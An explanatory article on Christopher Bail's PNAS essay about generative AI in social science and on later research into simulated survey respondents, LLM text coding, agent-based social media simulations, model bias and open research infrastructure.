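# Christopher Bail's "Can Generative AI Improve Social Science?" and the debate over simulated research subjects

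## What is Bail's essay, and what did it say generative AI could do?

*Can Generative AI improve social science?* is an essay by the sociologist Christopher Bail, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2024. Bail argued that generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content, could improve surveys, experiments, the analysis of large bodies of text and computer simulations of social life. He also described the harm it could do to research. In the most disputed of these uses, researchers have a language model fill in a questionnaire or take part in an experiment in place of a human subject.

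Bail is a professor of sociology at Duke University, where he studies political polarization and social media and co-founded the Polarization Lab. According to his Duke profile, his 2021 book *Breaking the Social Media Prism* inspired Twitter to change its policies on misinformation and polarization.

### The technology and the methods

Most of Bail's proposals depend on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A developer trains such a model on a vast amount of text by having it predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) and adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the right word more probable. When a user types a prompt, the model calculates the probability of each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In a 2023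 draft of the essay, titled *Can Generative AI Improve Social Science Research?*, Bail compared this process to a search engine's auto-complete function, on a much larger scale.

In persona prompting, a researcher uses the prompt to describe the person the model should imitate, such as a retired 68-year-old nurse who lives in Ohio and votes Republican. A model that answers a survey this way is called a simulated respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample.

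Three research methods come up throughout the essay. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly divides respondents into groups, shows each group a different text or picture, and then asks everyone the same question. Because the groups were chosen at random, a large enough difference in their answers suggests that the material had an effect. Text coding means sorting texts into categories, such as topic or political stance, so that a researcher can count and compare them. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many artificial individuals interact while the researcher looks for group patterns that nobody programmed directly.

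### The 2023 draft and the published essay

The draft is longer than the published essay, and the latest date in its reference list is May 11, 2023. Both abstracts cover opportunities first and then limitations, and both end with the idea that progress in AI will require a deeper understanding of human behavior. The PNAS abstract is more confident. In the draft, Bail set out to "assess the potential" of the technology, while in the PNAS abstract he argued that the potential exists and listed survey research first.

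Bail names bias and the difficulty of repeating a study as problems in both abstracts. Only the 2024 abstract includes environmental impact, a flood of low-quality research, and his proposed remedy of an open-source infrastructure for research on human behavior. The draft's abstract ends with a call for social scientists and AI researchers to work together.

The published abstract no longer mentions the everyday help that Bail had discussed for several pages in the draft. He thought that wider access to programming might be among generative AI's most important contributions, since most doctoral programs in social science did not require students to learn it. A novice could ask ChatGPT to write a simulation of how social networks shape polarization, then ask what a single line of the code does. For help with writing, he cited the economist Anton Korinek's suggestion that scholars ask a model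 to find weaknesses in their arguments. He was warier about literature reviews, and recalled that Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for navigating scientific literature, after three days of inaccurate answers. He also asked one research tool for new questions about social media and polarization, his specialty, and considered two of the eight it produced fairly good.

In slides from a talk he gave in 2024 or later, Bail still focused on text analysis, synthetic surveys, synthetic experiments and agent-based models. He also added a heading on blending simulation with human experiments, which appears in neither abstract.

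### Experiments and simulated respondents

The most modest proposal in the draft is to use generative AI to create materials that researchers show to human subjects. A study of racial discrimination in hiring might present photographs of a white and a Black applicant and ask how employable each seems. Photographs of two real people also differ in other ways, such as age or expression, that could influence the answers. Bail suggested that generated images and short fictional descriptions could make such materials more comparable and more realistic, and protect the privacy of people whose pictures researchers would otherwise use.

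Bail had some evidence that AI-written text would be good enough. Sarah Kreps and colleagues found that GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, could write news stories on international affairs that readers judged as credible as journalists' stories. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people largely could not tell whether GPT-3 or a human had written a job posting or a dating profile. Bail called this a relatively low bar, because a model has few chances to make mistakes in a short text.

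Replacing human subjects requires far more of a model. Here Bail relied mainly on Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-3 could give fairly accurate survey answers for people of different demographic backgrounds, and on studies in which GPT-3 reproduced classic experiments. These included Stanley Milgram's, in which participants obeyed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Bail noted that the team that simulated Milgram's experiment could not get GPT-3 to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds," the tendency of a group's average guess to be more accurate than most individual guesses.

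Bail concluded that silicon samples would "not soon displace" surveys of real people, but might help researchers pre-test a questionnaire, or perhaps a survey experiment, before paying to send it to a large human sample. A misleading pre-test matters less because the human survey that follows can correct it. Bail also suggested that researchers planning a study that might distress people could first run it on simulated subjects and look for signs of harm, though he knew of nobody who had tried this.

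Bail also proposed using generative AI to fill out group experiments. To study when people give in to a majority, for example, a researcher could place one real participant among automated discussants and vary how many of them hold each opinion. This would save money and a lot of scheduling, since the researcher would not have to bring a dozen volunteers online at once.

However, the studies Bail cited on mixed groups of humans and AI show that an artificial participant can change the behavior an experimenter hopes to measure. When Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues added a highly skilled AI player to teams in a cooperative cooking game, the humans performed worse and trusted each other less. In another study, automated teammates designed to perform badly improved the behavior of the people around them. Bail wrote that no "gold standard" study had yet shown that groups of automated agents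 accurately simulate humans, and he advised social scientists to proceed with caution.

### Text coding

Bail considered text coding perhaps the most promising task for research assistants to hand over to generative AI. Researchers had used software to code text for years, but it either found patterns without interpreting them or needed examples that people had labeled by hand, whereas a language model needs only instructions.

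Early results on coding text looked strong. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues gave a model the full text of each tweet and the instructions that human coders receive. They reported that it identified topics, stances and framing better than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Bail added that such workers are probably less accurate than coders whom researchers train in person. Jonathan Mellon and colleagues compared GPT-3 with highly trained coders on statements about British elections, and the model chose the same category 95% of the time. Caleb Ziems and colleagues ran the broadest test, using hand-coded datasets from several disciplines. Models did reasonably well, particularly on data from political science and sociology, but accuracy varied by topic and the team still recommended human supervision.

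These studies measured how often the model and the human coder chose the same label. Social scientists usually go on to use the labels to test a hypothesis, and errors can ruin that test even when agreement is high. Suppose two parties issue 1,000 statements each, and exactly 100 from each party concern immigration. A model labels 95% of the 2,000 statements correctly, but all 100 of its errors mark other statements by the first party as being about immigration. The researcher would then find that the first party talks about immigration twice as often as the second, when both talk about it equally often.

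In the draft, Bail had asked for urgent work on the direction of such errors. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues studied their consequences in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from published social science, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses that a researcher might plausibly pose. They then checked whether each test led to the same conclusion as the reference labels. The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models in the study, and for half with small models.

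Missed effects were more common than false ones. Even when a model's labels correctly showed an effect, the estimate of its size was often badly off. The risk also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for some models when they classified ideology or framing, categories that political scientists often care about. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the conventional threshold of statistical significance.

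Baumann and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes, so their 31% may not apply to the models of late 2026. But a model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that they could explain, and prompt wording for less than 1%. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed closely.

The same freedom to choose a model and a prompt makes cheating easy. By picking among the 18 models and a few paraphrased prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect and reversed the direction of a real effect in 68% of cases.

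Using just 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without a statistical correction. Corrections can also reduce false positives, but they made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects. Bail's virtual research assistant is therefore usable for sorting a large archive but risky for deciding whether a small difference between two groups exists. Few researchers had made this distinction. Of 93 papers on the method that Baumann and colleagues reviewed, 85 recommended language models for coding, and 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model.

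### Agent-based models

Agent-based models in social science date to the early 1970s, when the economist Thomas Schelling used them to study residential segregation. In his model, households from two groups move when too few of their neighbors resemble them, and neighborhoods can become sharply divided even if nobody wants complete separation. Such models are appealing because they show how individual choices can produce a collective pattern. Their weakness, according to Bail, is that the simulated individuals follow a few simple rules in a made-up setting, so critics dismiss both the behavior and the setting as artificial.

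Language models offered a possible way to build agents that could talk, remember and react to context. Bail's main example was a study he called pioneering, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a town. They used ChatGPT to control a few dozen characters, each with a personality and an occupation (one was a gregarious pharmacist). Their software stored summaries of what had happened to each character and fed them into later prompts. The characters settled into daily routines. When one announced a party, the news spread through the town without anyone having scripted it. Others discussed whether to go, and one invited another as a date.

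Bail proposed an experiment that would test a social theory, which Park's team had not done. A researcher could build a network of agents from the characteristics or past messages of real social media users and plant a false statement in it. The researcher could vary the size of the echo chamber and how much the political beliefs inside it differ, then measure how far the falsehood travels before an agent challenges it, and perhaps what happens to the agents who spread it when they meet counter-arguments. Bail conceded that the simulation might be far from reality, but he thought it would still improve greatly on models that reduce political belief to a binary rule.

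Within months Bail had helped to build something similar. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, compared three ways of choosing what users see. Its 500 agents were based on self-reported Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Study, a survey of political attitudes. Each agent received one respondent's demographic traits, politics and news habits, and GPT-3.5 invented a name and further hobbies. The simulation covered roughly one day, July 1, 2020. Agents chose a news story from a list of 15 and shared it with a comment. Other agents then saw a selection of these posts and could like or reply to them, and their reactions affected what the next agents saw.

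The first feed showed each agent popular posts from the 30 accounts it followed, most of them politically similar to the agent. The second showed popular posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, also drew on everyone's posts but ranked them by the number of likes they had received from members of the party opposing the author's. The team measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. They measured contact between the parties with an index that runs from −1, when all interaction stays within a party, to 1, when all of it crosses party lines.

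| Feed | Toxicity | Cross-party index, comments | Cross-party index, likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 |
| Popular posts from all accounts | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 |
| Posts liked by the opposing party | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.18 |

Opening the feed to everyone brought more contact and nearly 50% more toxicity, apparently because agents responded to posts that provoked them, which made those posts more visible. The bridging feed had the lowest toxicity of the three, and about two-thirds of its comments crossed party lines. The difference in likes is partly a result of the design, since the bridging feed promotes posts that the other party has already liked. The toxicity result is more interesting because it follows less directly from the design.

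It is unclear how well the simulation represents real people. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* calls its findings preliminary. The researchers had checked the output only with automated tools, not yet with human judges. The paper notes that language models tend to be more polite and articulate than actual users, although the toxicity in the simulation was close to the level on American Twitter at the time. It presents the simulation as a way to explore possible designs that later research could test.

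In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Amsterdam researchers Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reported less encouraging results from a newer simulation. They let 500 agents decide whom to follow. Partisan clusters formed without any elaborate algorithm, and about a tenth of users collected at least three-quarters of all followers. They then tested six remedies from the research literature. Showing posts from strangers in chronological order spread attention far more evenly but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. A bridging feed weakened that link, but it moved the cross-party index for follows only from −0.84 to −0.74, and attention became slightly more concentrated.

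This does not refute the 2023 result, because the two studies differed in both the feed and the index. The 2023 bridging feed ranked posts by likes from opponents, while the later one ranked them by signs of empathy and reasoning in the text. The later index also measured whom agents followed rather than whose posts they liked or answered. Together, the studies show that results can depend heavily on how a modeler defines "bridging."

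It is harder to know whether either simulation resembles a real platform in the respects that matter. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents and found that 15 relied on subjective checks alone, such as whether the behavior looked believable to the researchers, paid online workers or even another language model. Park's team tested its simulated town in a similar way, by interviewing the characters and having human judges rate the answers for believability. Larooij and Törnberg wanted evidence that a model captures the mechanism it is meant to study. By that standard, a realistic level of toxicity does little to validate a study of news feeds, which needs evidence that real partisans would react to the posts in each feed as the simulated ones did. The final version of the review,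 published in November 2025, is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

The problem persists with newer models. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Every agent was described as a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff. The researchers changed only the layout of that description, from a paragraph to a bulleted list or a table. This changed the cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but by only one point with another leading model. A researcher who tested one layout on one model could not have detected this variation.

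Ye and colleagues would therefore require more checks for stronger claims. If a simulation only suggests ideas for later study, which is how Törnberg's team presented theirs, researchers need to show that the result does not depend on one prompt, one model or one random start. Bail's misinformation experiment would need much more, because it would be used to explain why a falsehood spreads. The researcher would have to vary the agents' descriptions and memories, the rules of interaction and the shape of the network, and find the same answer each time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) describes methods for validating such simulations as "nascent."

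## What risks did Bail see, and why did he want open research infrastructure?

In the 2023 draft, Bail introduced the risks of generative AI with an open letter from March of that year, in which several thousand people called for a pause in developing new models. He wrote in a note that most AI experts rejected the idea that AI would surpass human intelligence and threaten human existence. That assessment dates from spring 2023.

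Bail's own, narrower worry was that companies disclosed too little about how they trained, tested and released their models for anyone to know yet whether researchers should use them. That secrecy worsens several of the risks below and helps explain why he later called for open infrastructure.

### Bias

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up people's prejudices. Developers then adjust the models using human feedback, which can add the preferences of whoever gives it. Bail pointed out that nobody knew whether GPT-4's safeguards protected young liberals in Silicon Valley better than elderly conservatives in rural areas.

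His main evidence came from a study that compared language models with survey respondents, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, then compared these probabilities with how the general public and 60 demographic groups had answered.

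Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two sets of answers match perfectly, and it gives partial credit for close answers. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all," and everyone in a group answers "a great deal." A model that always picks the next option down scores 0.67, because it is one step away out of a possible three, while a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

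Each of the 60 groups resembled the public as a whole more closely than any model did. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All nine models poorly matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and those who often attend religious services.

Bail's draft says most of the models were considerably more liberal than the population, but the results are more mixed. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates and to people with lower incomes. Liberals were the best-matched ideological group for only two of the nine models, both tuned by OpenAI with human feedback. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its answers were close to a caricature of Democrats, who in reality disagree with one another. For example, it put approval of Joe Biden above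 99%.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that almost none of the workers who gave feedback on an earlier OpenAI model were 65 or older, which might explain the poor match with older people. They could not confirm this because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workers behind its commercial models.

Bail thought persona prompting could partly correct such biases. Santurkar's team tried it with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models improved modestly, but usually by a similar amount for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. These models are now several generations old, and their particular leanings are weak evidence about current models.

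Persona prompting has another limit in old and new models alike, because researchers have to know about a bias before they can try to correct it. When the training data is secret, Bail argued, researchers can examine only "known unknowns." If isolated elderly people have no way to complain about how AI represents them, nobody may think to test for bias against them. Santurkar's team found the problem with older people without seeing the training data, but only because Pew asks respondents their age. They could not have found a bias against a group that the survey does not identify. With public training data, researchers could at least check whose writing is missing.

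Bail also saw a possible use for bias. Many social scientists study prejudice, and a model that reproduces prejudice might help them simulate how it works in real settings. They could also vary a prompt thousands of times and record which pronouns the model chooses, which might reveal forms of gender discrimination in the online text it learned from. Both uses assume that researchers can carefully control the bias, which Bail called a major assumption. The researchers who wrote a 2023 article on AI and social science in *Science* also warned that developers may remove the prejudice a sociologist wants to study, Lab Manager reported.

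### Consent

Researchers cannot check a live conversation with a model in advance, as they can a generated photograph. The model might insult participants or tell them something false, so Bail considered their informed consent critical. Yet telling participants about the AI can spoil the experiment. In his proposed study of majority pressure, people might ignore the opinions of discussants they know to be software. The researcher also could not tell whether they were reacting to what the software wrote or to AI in general.

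One compromise is to tell everyone that they may meet an AI, then use both human and automated participants. Bail warned that an automated participant could still provoke conflict between the humans, and that content filters and careful testing would not eliminate the risk. His field had already drawn criticism for enrolling internet users in experiments without their consent. He endorsed the sociologist Matthew Salganik's call for researchers to hold themselves to a higher standard than university ethics boards require, for example by first asking people how they would react to a planned study.

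This dilemma does not arise when the AI does not have to pass for a person. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested whether GPT-3 could improve online arguments about gun regulation. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people, all of whom gave informed consent, and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who did not. In randomly chosen conversations, GPT-3 periodically offered one partner three ways to reword a message before sending it. One restated the other side's point, another acknowledged that people may legitimately disagree, and the third was more polite. Participants could send a suggestion, edit it or keep their original message. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

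The assistant mostly benefited the partners of the people who used it. When it made at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt understood. Their willingness to respect political opponents rose by 2.5 points, and by roughly 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned suggestions, though only 44% of participants had conversations that long. People who used the assistant did not report a better conversation, but they also became more willing to respect opponents.

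The researchers had hoped the assistant would not change anyone's views on guns more than an ordinary conversation did, and it didn't. When they contacted participants again almost three months later, they found no sign that the benefits had lasted.

This design avoids the consent problem because Argyle and colleagues were studying how AI assistance affects conversations between humans. The design does not help researchers who need software to imitate a human convincingly.

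### Replication

Social scientists can normally check a published result by repeating the study. That may be impossible if the study used a proprietary model, which a company runs on its own servers without revealing how it works. Bail noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing how it had trained the model or even how large it was. He cited the political scientist Arthur Spirling, who warned that companies might change their training data or business models at any time (ChemistryViews, *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*). If a company alters a model and a second team then gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the change to the model caused the difference. If the company withdraws the model, the second team cannot run the same study at all.

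Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. On a slide about replicability, Bail showed six answers to the question in his essay's title, including "Yes, but human oversight is crucial" and "Potentially, if integrated thoughtfully into existing methodologies." These two answers are similar, but a researcher counting opinions might record the first as a yes and the second as a maybe. Researchers could deal with this kind of variation by asking the question many times and reporting the spread of answers.

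Researchers' choices can also change the result. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 real people who had answered questions about whether the world is just and about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Cummins varied the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and whether the model answered all the questions together or in separate requests. A researcher could defend most or all of the 252 resulting versions of the study.

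Among the real people, the correlation between the two measures was 0.26, so the measures tended to rise together, but weakly. Across the simulated versions, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The version closest to the human result used GPT-3.5 and gave 0.24. Raising only its randomness setting changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering the setting by the same amount changed it to 0.00.

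Some of this failure arises because 85 people are too small a sample to provide a precise benchmark. When Cummins repeatedly split the real respondents into two halves, the correlations in the halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated samples were typically off by 0.26. But the seven versions that did best in this comparison contained little or no demographic information, which undermines the idea of imitating particular people.

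Cummins's second test is harder to dismiss. It revisits the work by Argyle's team that had persuaded Bail that silicon samples were promising. In that work, GPT-3 predicted missing answers in the American National Election Study, and the team examined whether the simulated answers preserved the relationships among people's traits, attitudes and votes. The strengths of those relationships in the simulated data correlated at 0.72 with their strengths in the human data. Cummins tried 66 versions of the procedure on 500 respondents. Thirteen versions produced too few usable answers, and the correlations for the rest ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Newer models did no better than older ones in either test, though the newest that Cummins used were small versions of GPT-5.

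Cummins recommends that researchers choose their human benchmark in advance and report results under every plausible setting. They should also pick the best setting on one half of the human data and test it on the other. This worked fairly well with the election data, where the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. It failed with the two psychological measures. The chosen setting almost exactly reproduced the human correlation in the first half, but gave −0.02 in the second half, where the human figure was 0.36. The method also requires researchers to survey real people first, which reduces the savings that make simulation attractive.

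A simulation can also give consistent answers that are wrong. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using human samples and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a summary from the research centre that issued their paper (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the results passed 59% of consistency checks on average. Creating a varied set of personas first and then expanding it raised this to 86%, compared with 87% for humans. But on the team's measure of agreement with human answers, the average stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions.

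A second team could therefore replicate a false result very closely. Researchers with access to the same model can repeat a study, but they still need human data to find out whether its conclusion is true.

### Energy use and low-quality research

Running a model uses electricity, and simulations can use a lot of it because extra respondents cost so little to add. Checks that make a simulation more trustworthy can also greatly increase its energy use. Cummins, for example, generated 21,420 artificial participants to simulate 85 people under every setting.

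Generative AI also makes it easy to produce a plausible paper. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* (Hosseini, Horbach and colleagues, 2025) warned that the technology could help paper mills, businesses that fabricate and sell scholarly manuscripts. Investigators used to spot such papers by their nonsensical phrases, but fluent machine-written text may be harder to catch. Legitimate use has grown too. *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the number of published social science articles using generative AI tools rose by about 500% from 2023 to 2024. That figure does not measure the articles' quality, but it suggests how fast a careless method could spread.

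In the draft, Bail feared that bad output would also contaminate future models. Some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, had built bots that posted AI-written answers, some of which were completely wrong. The site banned the practice, but future models may still train on similar errors elsewhere. Developers could watermark AI text by having a model favor certain words, which would make the text easier to recognize. Bail noted that this would not catch text from copied or open-source models without the watermark. The openness he later recommended therefore makes AI text harder to detect.

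### The case for open infrastructure

In the published abstract, Bail proposed building open-source infrastructure for studying human behavior to address many of these problems. He argued that it would give researchers broad access to high-quality tools, and that AI cannot progress without a deeper understanding of social forces.

The first reason is fairness. A scholar at a poorer university may be unable to afford thousands of simulated interviews or someone to run them. *Fault Lines* distinguishes inequality in access to AI tools from inequality in how scholars use them and in the recognition and resources that follow. Free tools would directly reduce inequality in access, but they would do less about the other kinds, which also depend on training and reputation.

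Bail had developed the second reason in the draft. A chatbot usually serves one person at a time, but he expected that AI agents would need to work in groups, where they would have to follow norms that everyone takes for granted and that are "rarely captured by our pens (or keyboards)." He called this ability the "social sense," a term from the sociologist William H. Sewell. Because social scientists study how networks and institutions shape what individuals do, he predicted that they might become central to efforts to build this sense into AI.

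This gives AI developers a good reason to work with social scientists, but it does not show that the resulting tools should be open, because a company could hire the same experts and keep their work private. The need for fair access and the problems of hidden bias and replication are stronger arguments for openness.

Others had made similar arguments before Bail's essay was published. Spirling urged researchers to develop open models together. According to Lab Manager, Dawn Parker, who co-wrote the *Science* article, said that language models for social science must be open-source, ideally with data that anyone can scrutinize.

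### What "open" means

Many models that people call open are only open-weight. Their developers let anyone download the trained parameters, or weights, but may keep the training data secret. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with its code and training data.

| Type of model | Can researchers keep an unchanged copy? | Can they inspect the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | No | No |
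| Open-weight | Yes | Often not |
| Open-source | Yes | Yes |

With an open-weight model, a researcher can store the exact version used in a study and keep using it even if the developer withdraws it. Researchers can also run the model on a university's own computers, so they need not send confidential interviews to an outside company. But without the training data, they still cannot see whose writing the developer left out.

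Open weights are now common. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, list 23 model families and mark all but two as having downloadable weights. They advise social scientists to start with small, open models and to prioritize replicability over scores on standard tests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls today's closed models "generally ill-suited for scientific purposes," with some notable exceptions, and urges scholars to justify their choice of model in each study.

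Open models can, however, be less accurate than proprietary ones. In Cummins's reanalysis of the election data, a proprietary model produced the best match and an open-weight model produced the worst. This is too little evidence to rank the two types of model in general, but researchers may sometimes have to choose between the model that best fits their human data and one they can preserve.

### What exists now

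The Swiss model Apertus comes close to the openness Bail wanted. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to use Alps, a public supercomputer. With *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers released two models that can also process images and audio. They published the weights, training code, data preparation tools and copies of the model saved during training. A separate charter states the principles that guide the models' behavior.

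According to *Apertus 1.5*, such projects are becoming rarer as models grow more expensive to build, and fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones. Apertus is also a general-purpose model, so social scientists would still have to establish how well it imitates people.

Some of the data for such tests is already public. Santurkar and colleagues released their survey questions, human answers and code, Argyle and colleagues deposited anonymized conversations from the gun experiment, and Cummins shared the simulated responses. But each dataset covers only the topics of one study. Cummins found that a setting that worked well for one task could do badly on another, so researchers would need human benchmarks for many more topics.

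Bail has also helped train people who could use such resources. He co-founded the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science, which grew from one location to more than 50 worldwide in nearly ten years, according to ODISSEI's *The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science with Chris Bail*. He also directs the Society-Centered AI Initiative at Duke University. The institutes began well before his essay, and there is no evidence that the essay led to Apertus.

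These models, datasets and training programs do not yet form a shared system. A scholar may be able to download a model but lack the computing power to run it, or have computing power but no suitable human data. Even open models depend on private companies. Stoltz and colleagues point out that businesses own the main sites that distribute them, including Hugging Face and GitHub, and that Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for the graphics processors that run them. They suggest Zenodo as a possible non-profit alternative for distributing models. Academics already use this repository, run by the European research organization CERN, to store data and replication code.

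## How closely do simulated respondents match real people?

Bail's cautious optimism about silicon samples rested largely on a study of GPT-3 by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, *Out of One, Many* (2023). The researchers turned the survey records of real participants in the American National Election Study into short first-person descriptions that gave traits such as race, age, ideology and party. Each description ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted, and GPT-3 completed it.

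Argyle's team was looking for what it called algorithmic fidelity, which means that the links between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model's output resemble those in a wide range of human groups. A model that always sounds like a young liberal lacks this property, even if it imitates young liberals accurately.

GPT-3's simulated votes matched real people's votes in 85–89% of cases for the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. It could not have memorized the 2020 result, because its training text ended before the vote. GPT-3 also listed words to describe Democrats and Republicans, and human judges could barely tell its lists from those written by people.

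These scores are out of date, since GPT-3 is several generations old. They are also less impressive than they look, because the descriptions included party and ideology, and almost anyone can guess how a strong Republican voted. GPT-3 was nearly always right about strong partisans but not much better than chance about independents.

Later researchers have used simulated respondents to predict a population's average answer, the differences between groups, a particular person's answers, and the effect of an experimental treatment. A model can do well at any one of these and badly at the others.

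### Average answers

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center, which polls the American public, published its own test of whether AI-generated data could duplicate the results of high-quality opinion polls (Smith et al., 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The researchers used digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from detailed data about real individuals. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also made some opinions look nearly universal (chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*), a flaw Santurkar's team had found in an OpenAI model three years earlier.

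Simulated respondents came closer on a familiar question in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey firm Verasight. They missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points, slightly more than the expected difference between two human surveys. But the model also predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump. If half the sample disapproved, that error alone would have raised his simulated approval rating by ten points, so errors in the other direction must have offset part of it.

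Verasight later simulated polls of 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms. According to its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.) The simulated polls were less accurate, though not hopeless, on a subject that journalists and pollsters cover exhaustively.

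Pew and Verasight both survey real people, and Verasight sells that service, so both have a stake in how simulated respondents compare. But neither controls election results, which provide an independent benchmark.

### Differences between groups

A model can get a population's average right while being wrong about the groups within it. Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a policy. If a model estimates 90% and 10%, its overall average of 50% is correct, but it is off by 30 points for each group. Guessing 50% for both groups would be off by only 10 points for each.

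Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Ratto used persona prompting to get the models' answers for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. These answers were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer.

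That comparison is demanding in one respect, because a researcher needs a real survey to know the average. But anyone who uses persona prompting to study groups hopes to learn how they differ, and in this test the differences the models produced between groups made the estimates worse. Accuracy was lowest for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Policymakers might most need to check the views of these same groups.

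*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) gives a more favorable picture. It examined 382 differences between groups in recent European opinion surveys, all larger than chance would easily explain. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of 79–83% of them right, counting answers that repeated the national figure as half right. When the models' answers differed from the national figure, they differed in the right direction 87–88% of the time. A conventional statistical model based on demographics scored 77%.

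This is consistent with Ratto, because the direction of a difference between groups is easier to get right than its size. The model in the invented example correctly identifies the more supportive group but still triples the error. The European models also appear to have started from each country's overall result and adjusted it, so they did not have to estimate the overall level of opinion.

Errors in the size of differences between groups are hard to fix with a simple correction, because they go both ways. Pew found that its twins tended to exaggerate these differences. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that its models understated or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups.

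Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. The three models also disagreed, sometimes distorting the same group's answers to the same question in different directions. Shrinking every gap by a fixed percentage would therefore improve some estimates and worsen others.

### Individual people

The most detailed evidence on simulating individuals comes from the team that built the simulated town Bail admired. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each person talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life and their views on society, then completed surveys, personality tests, economic games and five experiments.

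The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5. For each participant, the researchers gave the model different kinds of background information and asked it to predict answers they had withheld. They also had participants repeat the tests two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answers twice, and no simulation can reasonably predict a person's answers more accurately than that person can repeat them.

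| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers, General Social Survey | Correlation, personality traits | Average error, economic games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, or average choice in games | 59.3% | n/a | 0.28 |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
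| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of social attitudes, using a person's demographic traits improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over predicting the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers.

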